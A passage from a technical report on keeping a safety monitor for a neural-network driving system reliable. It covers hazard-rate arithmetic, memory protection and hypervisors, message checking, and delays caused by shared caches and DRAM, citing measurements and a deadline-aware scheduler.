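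In newer driving models that reason in words, the computing load depends on the scene by design. *CAR-VLA* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reason at length in complex scenes with little immediate risk, briefly in high-risk scenes and not at all in simple ones. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the slower path of such adaptive systems takes roughly 100 to 300 ms. An 8-billion-parameter model on Thor would need all of the memory bandwidth for about 15 ms per word fragment, so twenty extra fragments could load the memory for 300 ms, long enough to span thirty of the monitor's checks. Keeping the reasoning short in high-risk scenes should help the monitor, but only if the model recognises the risk. If it misclassifies a dangerous scene as complex but low-risk, the long computation will coincide with the error.

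None of this changes the hazard rate while the monitor still meets its deadline, and in the running example it has 7 ms to spare. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that whether extra computing causes a system failure depends, among other things, on how much slack the system has, which resources it shares and what it does when a result is late. But once the slack runs out, even short delays use up the budget. If the network delays the monitor for a tenth of a second in each hour, the monitor is missing for 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. Assuming the car cannot tolerate such a delay, that is 28 times the allowance for c and p together, even if the delays are unrelated to the network's errors.

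If delays and errors do coincide, averages become misleading. Suppose crowded streets make up 1% of driving time but produce half of the failures that need stopping. Suppose also that the monitor is too late with probability 10⁻⁴ in crowds and never elsewhere. Its average p over all driving is 10⁻⁶, and multiplying by r = 0.01 gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, exactly on target. The true rate is

0.01 × ½ × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

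or fifty times the target. In general, the true rate is the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which measures how far the error rate and the monitor's lateness rise together across scenes. Engineers can remove the covariance by making the monitor's timing equally good at every network load, even if the network still makes most of its mistakes in crowds. Otherwise they have to estimate p for the scenes in which the network fails.

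An analysis that starts from faulty elements may overlook the effect of a crowd, because no element has a fault. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending dependent failure analysis to such performance limits.

### Losses that someone notices

The formula treats every loss of the monitor as dangerous. If another part of the car notices the loss and brings the car to a safe state in time, the passengers are delayed but not endangered. Let d be the chance that this works. The hazard rate becomes

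h = r[c + (1 − c)p](1 − d).

With c = 10⁻³ and a negligible p, the car meets the target if d is at least 99.9%. The loss of availability is small because the network already makes the car stop once every hundred hours, and these joint failures account for only one in a thousand of those stops.

However, d differs greatly between kinds of loss. It can be high when the monitor's messages stop or come late, because a brake controller or a watchdog timer can detect this. It is near zero when the monitor keeps reporting "all clear" from overwritten data, so c must still be near 10⁻⁶ for that kind of failure. The detector must also keep working after the fault that disabled the monitor. If both rely on the same clock and that clock stops, both fail and d is zero.

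Detecting failures also lowers p, because it limits how long the monitor can stay broken unnoticed. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of reliability models, divides dangerous failures into three groups: those that diagnostics find during operation, those that only a periodic test finds, and those discovered only when the system has to act. It also gives each group its own factor for common causes. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently at 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the car tests it before every one-hour drive, a failure stays hidden for half an hour on average, so p is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If nothing tests it during 10,000 hours of driving, p averages 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the entire budget.

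ISO 26262 calls a fault latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not perceive it. Semiconductor Engineering's glossary entry *ISO 26262* gives 90% as the minimum for the standard's latent-fault metric at ASIL D. In an automated car, the monitor can easily fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing visible while the network drives well.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

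Giving up availability for safety works only if the machine can reach a safe state. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that the monitor arrangement implicitly treats loss of function as less of a concern than wrong function. A drone that loses function in flight may crash. Giacomossi and colleagues estimate that a six-rotor drone with a motor fault tips beyond recovery within 80 to 150 ms, so the system has about a tenth of a second to detect the fault and respond.

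Such a machine needs a fallback that keeps it flying or lands it. If u is the chance that the fallback fails when needed, stopping the network r times per hour adds about ru to the hazard rate, however good the monitor is. With r = 0.01 and a target of 10⁻⁸, u must be below 10⁻⁶. Running the fallback on the same chip as the network recreates the original problem, because an event that makes the network fail may also disable the fallback and the monitor.

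A car is somewhere in between. It can stop, but stopping in a lane has its own dangers, and with r = 0.01 it would have to stop every hundred hours. Its makers therefore have a reason to reduce r even if the monitor never fails.

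## Memory protection, hypervisors and checked messages

The simplest way for the network to corrupt the monitor is a stray write. For example, a bug in the network's software might store a value at the wrong address and overwrite the monitor's minimum distance of 35 metres. A modern chip has several barriers against this, and which one applies depends on where the write comes from.

### The path of a stray write

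Code that prepares camera images for the network might write past the end of an array. On every memory access, the processor core's memory management unit (MMU) translates the program's virtual address into a physical one, using page tables that the operating system maintains. If the tables for the network's process do not map the monitor's memory, the MMU blocks the write and the monitor's limit stays unchanged. The operating system normally ends the process, so the network stops running.

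The same bug is more dangerous inside the operating system, such as in the Linux GPU driver. Code at that level can reach all the memory that Linux controls and can damage the page tables themselves. The barrier here is a hypervisor, software that runs below the operating systems and divides the chip into virtual machines. The addresses that Linux treats as physical are then only intermediate, and the core translates them again through a second set of tables that only the hypervisor can change. Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, explain that Arm processors immediately stop any access that these tables don't allow and hand control to the hypervisor.

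Neither stage covers the GPU. An MMU sits inside a processor core and checks only that core's memory accesses. Accelerators such as the GPU, and DMA engines (circuits that copy data without involving a core), send their own requests to memory. To start a copy, a driver writes the source, destination and length into the device's registers, and every MMU allows these writes because they are legitimate. If the destination is wrong, the device can overwrite the monitor's limit even though no processor instruction has touched the monitor's memory. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in older microcontrollers. They could stop ordinary programs from setting up a transfer but could not restrict a transfer once it was running.

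An IOMMU closes the gap by translating and checking the addresses that devices use. In Arm's version, each request carries a Stream ID, a number that selects the tables and permissions for that device. If the hypervisor gives the GPU's stream access only to the network's memory, the misdirected copy fails. But the IOMMU protects only against devices whose requests pass through it, and Cunha and colleagues note that this is often only some of the devices. Devices can also delay one another while they wait for translations, which *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) examines.

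The last barrier is a firewall in front of the memory or peripheral. It checks each request's address and sender identifier against a short list of rules. If the rules forbid a write, the firewall returns an error or discards the data. This works against any sender, as long as the chip gives the network and the monitor different identifiers. On NXP's S32G processors, all Cortex-A53 cores in a cluster share one identifier. If the monitor and the network run on cores in the same cluster, the firewall cannot distinguish their requests, so the hypervisor's tables have to separate them.

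| Where the stray write starts | Barrier that should stop it | What configures the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own process | First stage of the MMU | The operating system, usually Linux |
| The Linux kernel or a driver in it | Second stage of the MMU | The hypervisor |
| The GPU or a DMA engine | IOMMU | The hypervisor |
| A device that bypasses the IOMMU | Firewall at the memory | Boot firmware or a separate security core |

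A barrier can be trusted only as far as the software that configures it. Linux has no ASIL, so an ASIL D argument cannot rely on the barrier in the first row of the table, even though it probably stops most stray writes in practice. The monitor needs at least the second stage and the IOMMU, and every device that bypasses the IOMMU needs a firewall or has to stay switched off.

### What a firewall costs

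Chipmakers have built firewalls in many incompatible ways. Several proposals would standardise them for RISC-V, an open processor architecture that is spreading into cars. One, RISC-V Worlds, gives each program or device a World ID that is attached to its requests. A "World checker" at each memory or peripheral holds the permissions for each world. Early versions allow 32 worlds, and newer proposals allow 128.

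Cunha and colleagues, some of whom work at the chipmaker Infineon, built the standard World checker, a modified one and a rival design called IOPMP. They put each into a small system with a single processor core and tested it in simulation and on a reconfigurable chip. To expose the full delay, they had a DMA engine send one-word requests one at a time. Both World checkers added two clock cycles to every access, however many rules they held. IOPMP added at least three. It searches its rules one group per cycle, so a match in the n-th group costs

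3 + (n − 1) cycles,

or ten cycles for the eighth group. The World checker avoids this by comparing all its rules at once. The researchers left out a fourth design that keeps permissions in tables in main memory, because its lookup time varies too much for real-time use.

For the monitor in the running example, the difference is small. If a DRAM access takes 100 ns and the checker runs at 1 GHz, the monitor's 1.2 ms of waiting is about 12,000 accesses. Two extra cycles per access add 24 µs and ten add 120 µs, while the monitor has 7 ms to spare. A fixed delay matters more for software that reads device registers word by word and has much shorter deadlines.

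The hardware overhead is more noticeable, with a 16-rule checker taking up about 15% of the small test system. This figure is weak evidence for a chip with a large GPU, because the researchers only assumed that a 64-rule checker would also take up 15% of a bigger system. Their comparison between designs is more informative. In the standard checker, each rule stores a permission for every world, and with 16 rules its share grew from 14.7% for 32 worlds to 18.1% for 128. A more compact encoding, which lists only the worlds that have access, stayed at 14.2% and saved about 5% of the chip area in the 64-rule estimate. It lets fewer worlds share a rule, but this matters little when the network and the monitor share only one buffer.

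A firewall's own rules also need protection from changes. *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) surveyed commercial microcontrollers and found that they restrict who may change a rule but not what the new rule may allow. If the neural network's communication software may adjust the rule for its own receive buffer, a bug could extend that rule to cover the monitor's memory. On chips where any matching rule can grant access, the monitor's own rule would not stop the software from writing there.

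The proposed remedy gives each rule an owner and keeps every change inside the boundary of an enclosing rule. Hardware checks each change before it takes effect. For eight rules, this added 7.1% to the checker system's logic and 1.2% to its storage elements, with no extra delay on normal accesses. If a car's memory layout never changes while it drives, firmware can avoid this overhead by setting the rules at start-up and locking them until the next restart.

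### Fixed partitions and shared cores

Hypervisors differ in how they share processor cores. A static-partitioning hypervisor gives each virtual core its own physical core and fixes the division of memory when the system is built or started. It also assigns each device and its interrupts to a single virtual machine. Bao and Jailhouse work only this way, and Xen, which was first developed for servers, can be configured to do so. Other hypervisors let several virtual machines take turns on a core, and a scheduler decides which runs next.

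In the running example, static partitioning leaves two cores idle for 7 ms after each 3 ms check. A scheduler could give that time to other work, but meeting the monitor's deadline would then depend on the scheduler and its settings. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) covers ten allocation policies in Bao, Xen, ACRN and Xvisor. None of them has a setting for how critical a virtual machine is, so engineers express this indirectly, through priorities, time budgets or fixed timetables. Few of the policies check that the time promised to virtual machines fits within the time available. Xen's timetable scheduler does, and its budget scheduler gained such a check only in September 2026, in development code newer than the latest release.

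Even a guaranteed time budget may be too short for the monitor to finish its check. Xen's budget scheduler could reserve 3 ms in every 10 for the monitor, which is exactly what a check takes when nothing else is running on the chip. Once the network slows the monitor's memory accesses, the check needs more than 3 ms, and the scheduler may stop it before it finishes. Mignerey and colleagues deliberately left such memory effects out of their survey. With dedicated cores, the monitor can at least use the whole 10 ms.

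### The 2023 comparison and what has changed

Martins and Pinto measured how well static partitioning works. They ran Jailhouse, Xen, Bao and the seL4 microkernel with its CAmkES virtual-machine software on the same board, which had four Arm Cortex-A53 cores and a 1 MiB last-level cache. One virtual machine ran benchmarks that imitate automotive and industrial software. For the interference tests, a second virtual machine on two other cores wrote continuously to a buffer as large as the cache. They stress that this was not necessarily the worst case.

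| | Jailhouse | Xen | Bao | seL4 with CAmkES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from the hypervisor alone | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Up to 7% |
| Worst slowdown with interference | About 105% | About 105% | About 105% | About 125% |
| Interrupt latency, quiet | 1.1 µs | 2.8 µs | 0.8 µs | 9.4 µs |
| Interrupt latency with interference | 7.7 µs | 23 µs | 7.3 µs | 86 µs |
| Signal from one virtual machine to another | 1.5 µs | 4.6 µs | 1.9 µs | 18 µs |
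| Lines of source code | 12,100 | 67,300 | 8,400 | 55,000 |

The hypervisors themselves add little run time. Most of seL4's 7% slowdown occurred because its virtual-machine software mapped memory only in small pages, which makes address translation slower. When the researchers forced the other three hypervisors to use small pages, they slowed down by nearly as much.

Interference slowed the benchmarks far more, and they could take twice as long even though the other virtual machine never touched their memory. Colouring, which reserves part of the last-level cache for each virtual machine, reduced the worst added slowdown from 105 to 38 percentage points, but it also slowed some programs by up to 20% without interference. In later work on Bao, Costa, Moreira and colleagues (*SP-IMPact*, 2025) also say that static partitioning separates memory effectively but timing remains a significant challenge.

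The 86 µs interrupt latency is more than 400 times the latency without a hypervisor, but less than 1% of the period of a monitor that wakes every 10 ms. The order of delivery could matter more. Xen and Bao delivered waiting interrupts by priority, whereas Jailhouse and the seL4 setup delivered them in order of arrival, so an urgent radar interrupt might have to wait behind trivial ones.

Sharing hardware can also delay the monitor's start-up. A small real-time system, of the kind that might host a monitor, started in 1.7 seconds under the Bao hypervisor. When Linux started alongside it, it took 5.7 seconds, because the bootloader copied the large Linux image into memory before the hypervisor could start either system. The car therefore has to keep the network from driving until the monitor is running.

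Mignerey and colleagues found no commit to Jailhouse after January 2023, so a carmaker that chose it now would have to maintain it alone. The Bao Project's *Releases* page lists support in Bao 1.0.0 for simpler chips without an MMU and for IOMMUs on RISC-V. Version 2.0.0 followed in March 2026. Microkit, a newer framework for building systems on seL4, added support for virtual machines with several virtual cores in seL4's *Microkit Release 2.0.0* (2025).

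Xen has changed the most. AMD is preparing it for certification to ASIL D, and *The Final Phase of Xen Safety* (Stabellini, 2026) described the second and last phase as nearing completion in May 2026. It also reported an interrupt latency of 3 µs under interference but did not specify the hardware or the load, so the figure may not be comparable with the 23 µs in the 2023 study. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Xen Project Launches Shared Functional Initiative for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) announced five years of support for each release and a committee to maintain the safety documents jointly. Xen had not yet been formally certified at that point.

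### What the partitions still share

The hypervisor is the first thing that both virtual machines depend on. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association, requires the mechanism that separates programs to meet the highest ASIL of any software safety requirement on that control unit, which is ASIL D in the running example. A small hypervisor makes this easier, but its line count can leave out other software it relies on. Jailhouse, for example, starts from a running Linux system, which keeps special privileges and helps to start every other virtual machine. If that Linux system also hosts the neural network, the monitor depends on the software it should be protected from. seL4 has the strongest evidence, a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification, but in 2023 the proofs did not yet cover multicore systems.

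A hypervisor's product name alone does not show whether it is suitable for safety-related use. QNX (2026) warns that its standard hypervisor is not safety-certified and must not be used in safety-related production systems. QNX sells a separate version for those systems.

Xen used to have a problem like Jailhouse's because one privileged virtual machine, usually running Linux, both managed the others and owned most devices. Stabellini describes splitting this machine's role in two. A small control domain, preferably running a certified operating system, can pause or restart other virtual machines, while a hardware domain runs Linux and its many drivers. Engineers can also mark a virtual machine as "untargetable", which suits a monitor well because Xen then rejects requests from other virtual machines to act on it. The safety argument assumes that the firmware below Xen, which starts the chip,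 has at least Xen's integrity level.

The interrupt controller is shared too. On the chips in the 2023 comparison, its central part routes each interrupt to a core, so the hypervisor has to intercept every attempt to configure it. Otherwise the Linux system running the network could switch off the monitor's timer, and the monitor would never run. Some hypervisors can deliver interrupts straight to a virtual machine, which cut the latency in Martins and Pinto's tests to about 0.2 µs, close to that of a machine without a hypervisor, but they still have to control the central part.

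Clock, reset and power controls are harder to isolate, because chip designers often group them without regard to virtual machines. A hypervisor grants access to memory in pages of at least 4 KiB. If the registers that reset the GPU and those that reset the monitor's radar interface lie in the same page, a virtual machine allowed to reset one can also reset the other. Some chips move these controls to a small management processor, but Martins and Pinto note that its firmware may have no information about the hypervisor's partitions. The hypervisor can check each request itself, but this requires extra driver code developed to ASIL D. ZVEI also suggests protecting critical registers, for example by locking them after start-up or regularly comparing their contents with the expected values. For a reset line, a comparison may come too late, because one wrong write is enough to stop the device.

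A network's software also needs frequent access to the GPU, and a monitor that never uses the GPU may still depend on other shared services. NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts* lists servers through which virtual machines use shared parts of the Orin chip, including its boot and power processor and its security engine. According to NVIDIA (2025), DriveOS 7.0, its system software for Thor, no longer reserves a core for such services. They now run, along with the GPU server, on processor time contributed by the virtual machines. If the monitor's virtual machine contributes some of that time, work for the network can run on the monitor's cores.

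The Orin documentation also rules out multiple guest operating systems, so the network and the monitor cannot each have their own. If both ran in the one guest, the hypervisor's second-stage tables would not separate them. A carmaker could instead put the monitor on a safety island or a separate microcontroller. Otherwise the guest operating system would have to separate the two programs and meet the monitor's ASIL.

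### Bits that flip without a write

These barriers all check addresses, so they do not prevent memory disturbance errors, which can change the monitor's memory without any program writing to it. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows. Accessing one row very frequently can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. If the network's data and the monitor's data lie in adjacent rows, permitted accesses by the network could in principle change the monitor's distance limit.

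Error-correcting memory partly protects against memory errors. It stores extra bits with each block of data, which in DriveOS 7.0 allows it to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips in one block may pass as valid data, or the correction may make them worse. DriveOS can also take memory pages with uncorrectable errors out of use, or start a reset after such an error. A reset may interrupt the monitor as well as the network, but it replaces a silent error with one that the brake controller can detect.

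The monitor can also check its own data. ZVEI describes storing each critical value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and comparing the two copies before use. The method was intended to catch stray writes in systems without hardware memory protection, but it works whatever changed the value. If the copies are far apart in memory, a disturbance that changes one is unlikely to change the other to match. The monitor has only a few limits to store, so the method adds almost no overhead. Its program code and changing data need other protection, such as being moved out of DRAM into on-chip memory.

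### The channel that must stay open

The monitor still has to read the network's proposed path, whatever barriers separate the two. Hypervisors provide little more for this than shared memory and a way to signal that it contains a message. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots, notes that Jailhouse leaves the meaning of the messages to the software in the partitions. The monitor's developers therefore have to decide what happens when a message is wrong.

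The usual method is end-to-end protection. The sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message, and the receiver checks both, so neither has to rely on the software in between to carry the message correctly. AUTOSAR, a widely used software standard for cars, specifies modules for this. ZVEI recommends them where safety-related data passes through QM software, and adds that plausibility checks can catch single faults, such as a speed that falls from 100 km/h to zero within 20 ms.

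| Problem with the message | How the monitor can detect it |
|---|---|
| Lost | The counter skips a number, or no message arrives before a timeout |
| Late | The time stamp is too old |
| Repeated | The counter has not changed |
| Corrupted on the way | The checksum does not match |
| Malformed by the sender | The length or a value is outside its permitted range |
| One of too many | The monitor reads a fixed number per period and ignores the rest |

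The checks have to be used together because each misses some faults. A four-bit counter repeats after 16 messages, so if exactly 16 in a row are lost, the counter shows no gap and only a timeout reveals the loss. A 16-bit checksum misses about one in 65,000 random corruptions. This is tolerable for the path itself, because the monitor already has to judge bad paths.

A faulty network can also attach a correct checksum to a nonsensical path, so the monitor has to treat every field as potentially wrong, including those that describe the message. If it accepts a stated length of 5,000 points for a buffer that holds 50, it will read or overwrite its own memory beyond the buffer, and the MMU will not block this because the monitor is allowed to access that memory. "Not a number" values cause a less obvious problem. In standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether such a value is smaller or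 larger than another is false. A monitor that rejects a path when "distance < 35" is true would therefore let it pass, so it is safer to accept a path only when "distance ≥ 35" is true.

The monitor should wake on its own timer and read whatever is in the buffer. If it waits for a message, or for a lock that the network holds, a hung network will stop it too. Too many signals from the network can also delay the monitor. If each one takes 2 µs of its processor time, 3,500 signals in one period use up the whole 7 ms of slack. ZVEI recommends monitoring the rate of interrupts from QM software, but a monitor that reads the buffer on its own schedule can leave those signals switched off. When the buffer is full, a new message should replace the oldest one, since only the latest path matters and the network should never have to wait for space.

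The danger of a late path is that the monitor may put it in the wrong place. Its age alone is not dangerous, because the monitor compares it with fresh radar data every 10 ms. At 90 km/h the car travels 2.5 metres in 100 ms, so a path of that age is 2.5 metres out of position if the monitor assumes that it starts at the car's current position. The time stamp must record when the sensors took the underlying measurements. If the software records only the sending time, a frozen network that repeats an old path will appear up to date.

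The network might also change the path after the monitor has approved it. In shared memory this takes only one write, and no barrier blocks it because the network is allowed to write to that buffer. The monitor should therefore copy the message into its own memory, check the copy, and pass that copy to the steering and brake controllers. The monitor must add the counter and checksum to this final message at ASIL D, and the controllers must reject any path that arrives without them.

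## How a network slows a monitor through shared caches and memory

Memory protection checks addresses but does not limit how many permitted requests the network sends or how long the monitor's requests wait behind them. The delay can build up at several points between a processor core and DRAM.

### Evicted data

The last-level cache stores data in lines, usually of 64 bytes. When it is full, each new line displaces an old one. If the network's software displaces the monitor's radar data, the monitor has to fetch that data from DRAM again, which can take hundreds of processor cycles.

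Whether the GPU can evict the monitor's data from a cache depends on the chip. *Characterizing CPU-GPU Memory Sharing over Unified Memory Architecture* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. On one Intel desktop chip, the GPU and the processor cores share a 24 MB last-level cache, so the GPU can evict the cores' data directly. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, the GPU does not use the cores' caches, but both share a 4 MB cache in front of the main memory. At the Orin's full bandwidth of 205 gigabytes per second, a network reads 4 MB in about 20 µs, so the monitor's data is unlikely to stay there for long. The network's preparation and post-processing code runs on processor cores and can also evict data from any cache those cores share with the monitor.

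Engineers can prevent these evictions by reserving part of the cache for the monitor, but the network and monitor usually still share the cache's internal buffers.

### Full buffers inside the cache

A modern cache keeps serving requests while it waits for missing data. It records each miss in a miss register, which stays occupied until the data arrives from memory. When the cache evicts a line that a program has changed, it holds the line in a write-back buffer until memory can accept it. If the miss registers or the write-back buffer fills up, the cache accepts no further requests from any core, even for data it already holds.

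Earlier researchers had traced slowdowns of up to 21 times to full miss registers. Bechtel and Yun (2019) showed in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* that the write-back buffer could cause much larger ones. They used a Raspberry Pi 3, which has four Cortex-A53 cores and a 512 KB shared cache. One core repeatedly read an array that fitted in the cache while the other three wrote to arrays too large for it. The reading program took up to 346 times as long as it did alone.

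When Bechtel and Yun gave each core its own part of the cache, the reading program's miss rate fell from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program still slowed down by a similar factor, so eviction was not the main cause. They then simulated a processor with so many miss registers that they could not fill up. The cache still blocked, and a larger write-back buffer reduced the blocking. Prefetchers, circuits that fetch data before a program requests it, made the blocking worse. Stress programs that only read had little effect on the simpler processors, including the one in the Raspberry Pi 3.

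More realistic programs slowed down less, though computer-vision benchmarks on the Raspberry Pi 3 still took up to 81 times as long. Automotive and other embedded benchmarks, most of which fitted in a core's private cache, took at most 5.4 times as long. A small monitor that rarely needs the shared cache therefore has some natural protection.

The shared cache is divided into banks that work in parallel. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes how saturating a single bank can slow a program on another core up to tenfold, even when the cache is partitioned.

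### Banks and queues in main memory

Requests that miss the cache go to DRAM, where the time they take depends on their order. A DRAM bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Reading from the open row is quick, but before reading from another row, the bank must close the open row and open the new one.

Bechtel and Yun (2020), in *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, used a stress program that sent all its memory requests to different rows of one bank. Each request took longer, so the cache's buffers stayed full for longer. On an Odroid-XU4 board, this slowed a program whose data fitted in the shared cache by up to 111 times. The paper's introduction gives the maximum as 56 times, but its abstract and results give 111.

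The same program was barely affected on a Raspberry Pi 4, whose cache can track at least 19 unfinished reads, compared with 11 on the Odroid. A program that itself needed DRAM slowed down by up to 28 times. Across 32 benchmarks that were more realistic, the geometric mean slowdown was 11 times on the Odroid and 4.1 times on the Raspberry Pi. The new stress program used much less memory bandwidth than earlier ones but did more harm, so low memory traffic does not prove that a program is harmless.

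These experiments show what can happen on this hardware, but a driving network is unlikely to behave like the stress programs. The 2020 attack requires large memory pages, knowledge of how addresses map to banks, and cores that can run instructions out of order. A network is not designed to aim its requests at one bank. It also mostly reads weights from memory, whereas the 346-fold slowdown came from writing to memory. Still, 346 is not an established upper bound, because nobody has shown that these stress programs are the worst possible.

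Ordinary traffic can still delay the monitor in the queues of the interconnect and the memory controller. Arbiters are the circuits that choose which request goes next. According to *GPUguard*, designers build them for average or peak performance, which makes it very difficult to guarantee the timing of any program. Many memory controllers give priority to requests for a row that is already open. A network that reads its weights in order can produce a long run of such requests, and the controller may serve them before an older request from the monitor.

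Heavy memory traffic from other software can also make the network's output late. In *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019), four processor cores writing to DRAM made a neural accelerator take 2.5 times as long.

### Address translation for devices

The IOMMU keeps recently used address translations in a small buffer. If one device's translations displace another's, the second device has to wait while the IOMMU looks them up again.

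*Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* reports tests of this on a Xilinx ZCU104 board, where the buffer holds 64 translations. When eight DMA channels competed with a test device for the buffer, the device's average time for a 16-byte transfer rose from 185 to about 273 ns. In the worst case, with the device running at a higher clock speed, a transfer took 1.79 times as long. With the IOMMU off, the same competing traffic raised the average by only 5%.

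The extra delay was about 100 ns whatever the size of the transfer. It cut throughput by roughly a third for 16-byte transfers but by 2% for 4 KB ones. The monitor's reads go through the MMU, so they avoid this delay, but radar data may arrive through the IOMMU. If the radar interface sends 1,000 small transfers one after another, an extra 100 ns each makes the data 0.1 ms older. At 90 km/h the car moves 2.5 mm in that time, so the effect is negligible for this monitor.

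### Why neural networks are demanding neighbours

A language model's weights are far too large to stay in a cache, so they must be read from DRAM again for each word fragment, or token. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) put this traffic at 15.2 GB per token for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model they ran at 16 bits per parameter. The robot tasks they ran on the processor cores moved at most 1.6 GB per run.

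The traffic also lasts much longer than a monitor's check, so the monitor cannot wait for the network to finish. On the test machine, one token took 69 to 74 ms, or about seven of the monitor's 10 ms periods. A vision-language model took 285 ms to process an image.

A GPU runs so many threads at once that it can keep thousands of memory requests in flight, while the private data cache of a Cortex-A53 CPU core can handle only three unfinished misses at a time. On the chip that Zhang and Ma studied, the CPU's and GPU's shares of memory bandwidth appeared to depend on how many requests each kept in flight, which gives the GPU a large advantage.

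The load also changes from layer to layer. Some operations mostly calculate and others mostly move data. *PairSight* (2026) found that this difference also matters when two networks share a GPU. In the vision-language model, single operations took between a few hundredths of a millisecond and almost 5 ms, so a 3 ms check might run beside one heavy operation or dozens of light ones. Memory traffic also grows with the length of the input. Qwen3-8B read 1.6 times the volume of its weights to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and 18.9 times the volume of its weights for 16,384 tokens. A test with short prompts would miss most of the traffic that long prompts cause.

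### Measurements with real networks

Even a small network can disturb a task on other cores. Bechtel and Yun (2023), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, used two cores of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano to run a program that works out a camera's position. A lightweight network that estimates the direction of a driver's head ran on the GPU, and a separate core launched its work. Each program also had its own part of the cache.

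The network raised the median position error from 3 cm to more than 80 cm, although the program still processed over 97% of the camera images. The part that handled each image slowed only slightly, but the part that built the map in the background slowed considerably. A monitor built in the same way could finish every check on time and still compare the path with an outdated map of obstacles.

Zhang and Ma tested a much larger model, a language model, on NVIDIA's GB10. This chip powers a desktop machine, the DGX Spark, but has the same nominal memory bandwidth as Thor, 273 gigabytes per second. They ran four tasks on the processor cores: mapping obstacles, finding nearby points in a scan, estimating distances from two cameras, and searching a robot's stored memories. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when the language model ran at the same time. On a server whose H200 GPU has its own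 memory, the model did not slow them.

A further test showed that the slowdown came from the memory taking longer to serve reads. One core made a chain of memory reads, each of which needed the result of the previous one, so every delay added to the total time. When the GPU streamed data from memory, the average read time rose from 126.1 to 283.7 ns. The cache miss ratio hardly changed, which rules out eviction, and a chain of arithmetic that used no memory kept its speed, which rules out a slower processor. The extra 158 ns is about the time the memory needs to deliver 670 cache lines at full bandwidth.

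A network can slow a monitor even when the chip has spare memory bandwidth, because the monitor may be unable to use it. A core that could read 30 gigabytes per second alone got only 6.6 when it ran beside the language model, even though total traffic stayed about 50 gigabytes per second below the peak.

Running the model on fewer of the GPU's 48 processing units did little to reduce the slowdown. With 24 units, the median time of the robot tasks fell by 9%, but the model produced 14% fewer tokens. Most of the slowdown remained even with eight units, the minimum. By contrast, *Demystifying Memory Interference*, Serafini's doctoral thesis, reports that limiting the number of units effectively reduced interference on the AGX Orin and AGX Thor. The workload may explain part of the difference. In a synthetic test by Zhang and Ma, using 16 units reduced the delay per gigabyte when the GPU worked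 with 8-bit numbers, but made no clear difference with 16-bit numbers.

Engineers cannot directly measure how much memory traffic the network and the monitor each generate on the GB10, though this would normally be their first step. The chip's firmware exposes no counters in the memory controller and leaves MPAM, Arm's hardware for monitoring and dividing memory bandwidth, switched off.

### The delay in the running example

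The monitor's check takes 1.8 ms of work plus 1.2 ms of waiting for DRAM. If memory latency rises by a factor k, the check takes

1.8 ms + k × 1.2 ms.

The GB10 measurement gives k = 283.7 / 126.1 ≈ 2.25, so the check takes 4.5 ms and meets its 10 ms deadline. It would miss the deadline if k exceeded about 6.8.

| Condition | Waiting for DRAM | Whole check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1.2 ms | 3.0 ms |
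| Latency up 2.25 times | 2.7 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Latency up 2.25 times, and evictions double the DRAM accesses | 5.4 ms | 7.2 ms |
| Latency up 6.8 times | 8.2 ms | 10 ms |
| Latency up 20 times (assumed) | 24 ms | 25.8 ms |

The twentyfold rise is an assumption to illustrate a severe case. The slowdowns in the robot tasks on the GB10 were far smaller, and only the stress programs exceeded twentyfold. With a twentyfold rise, a bad path that arrived just after the monitor had read a good one could wait 25.8 ms for the next check to start and another 25.8 ms for the result. At 90 km/h, the car would travel 1.3 metres before the monitor commanded braking, compared with 33 cm when the monitor runs alone.

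The formula also assumes that the other 1.8 ms of the check stays the same, which is wrong if the shared cache blocks. Suppose the monitor spends 0.5 ms of that time reading from the shared cache, and blocking makes those reads take 20 times as long. The check then takes 1.3 + 10 + 1.2 = 12.5 ms and misses its deadline, even though DRAM is no slower.

### Scheduling the network around deadlines

Zhang and Ma built a scheduler, also called Ripple, that needs no bandwidth counters. It uses the fact that a model's memory traffic is predictable in volume, even though its timing is not. Ripple divides the model's work into units of about one layer, and the model can pause between them. It predicts the completion time of each protected job on the processor cores as

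a + κC,

where a is the time the job takes without interference, C is the number of gigabytes the GPU moves meanwhile, and κ is the delay per gigabyte. It updates a and κ whenever a job finishes. A job with deadline D then allows the GPU to move

(D − a) / κ

gigabytes, with cautious estimates of a and κ. Ripple releases this allowance gradually and starts only as many layers as fit within the tightest budget among the jobs now running. Since the traffic delays all those jobs, it counts against every one of their budgets.

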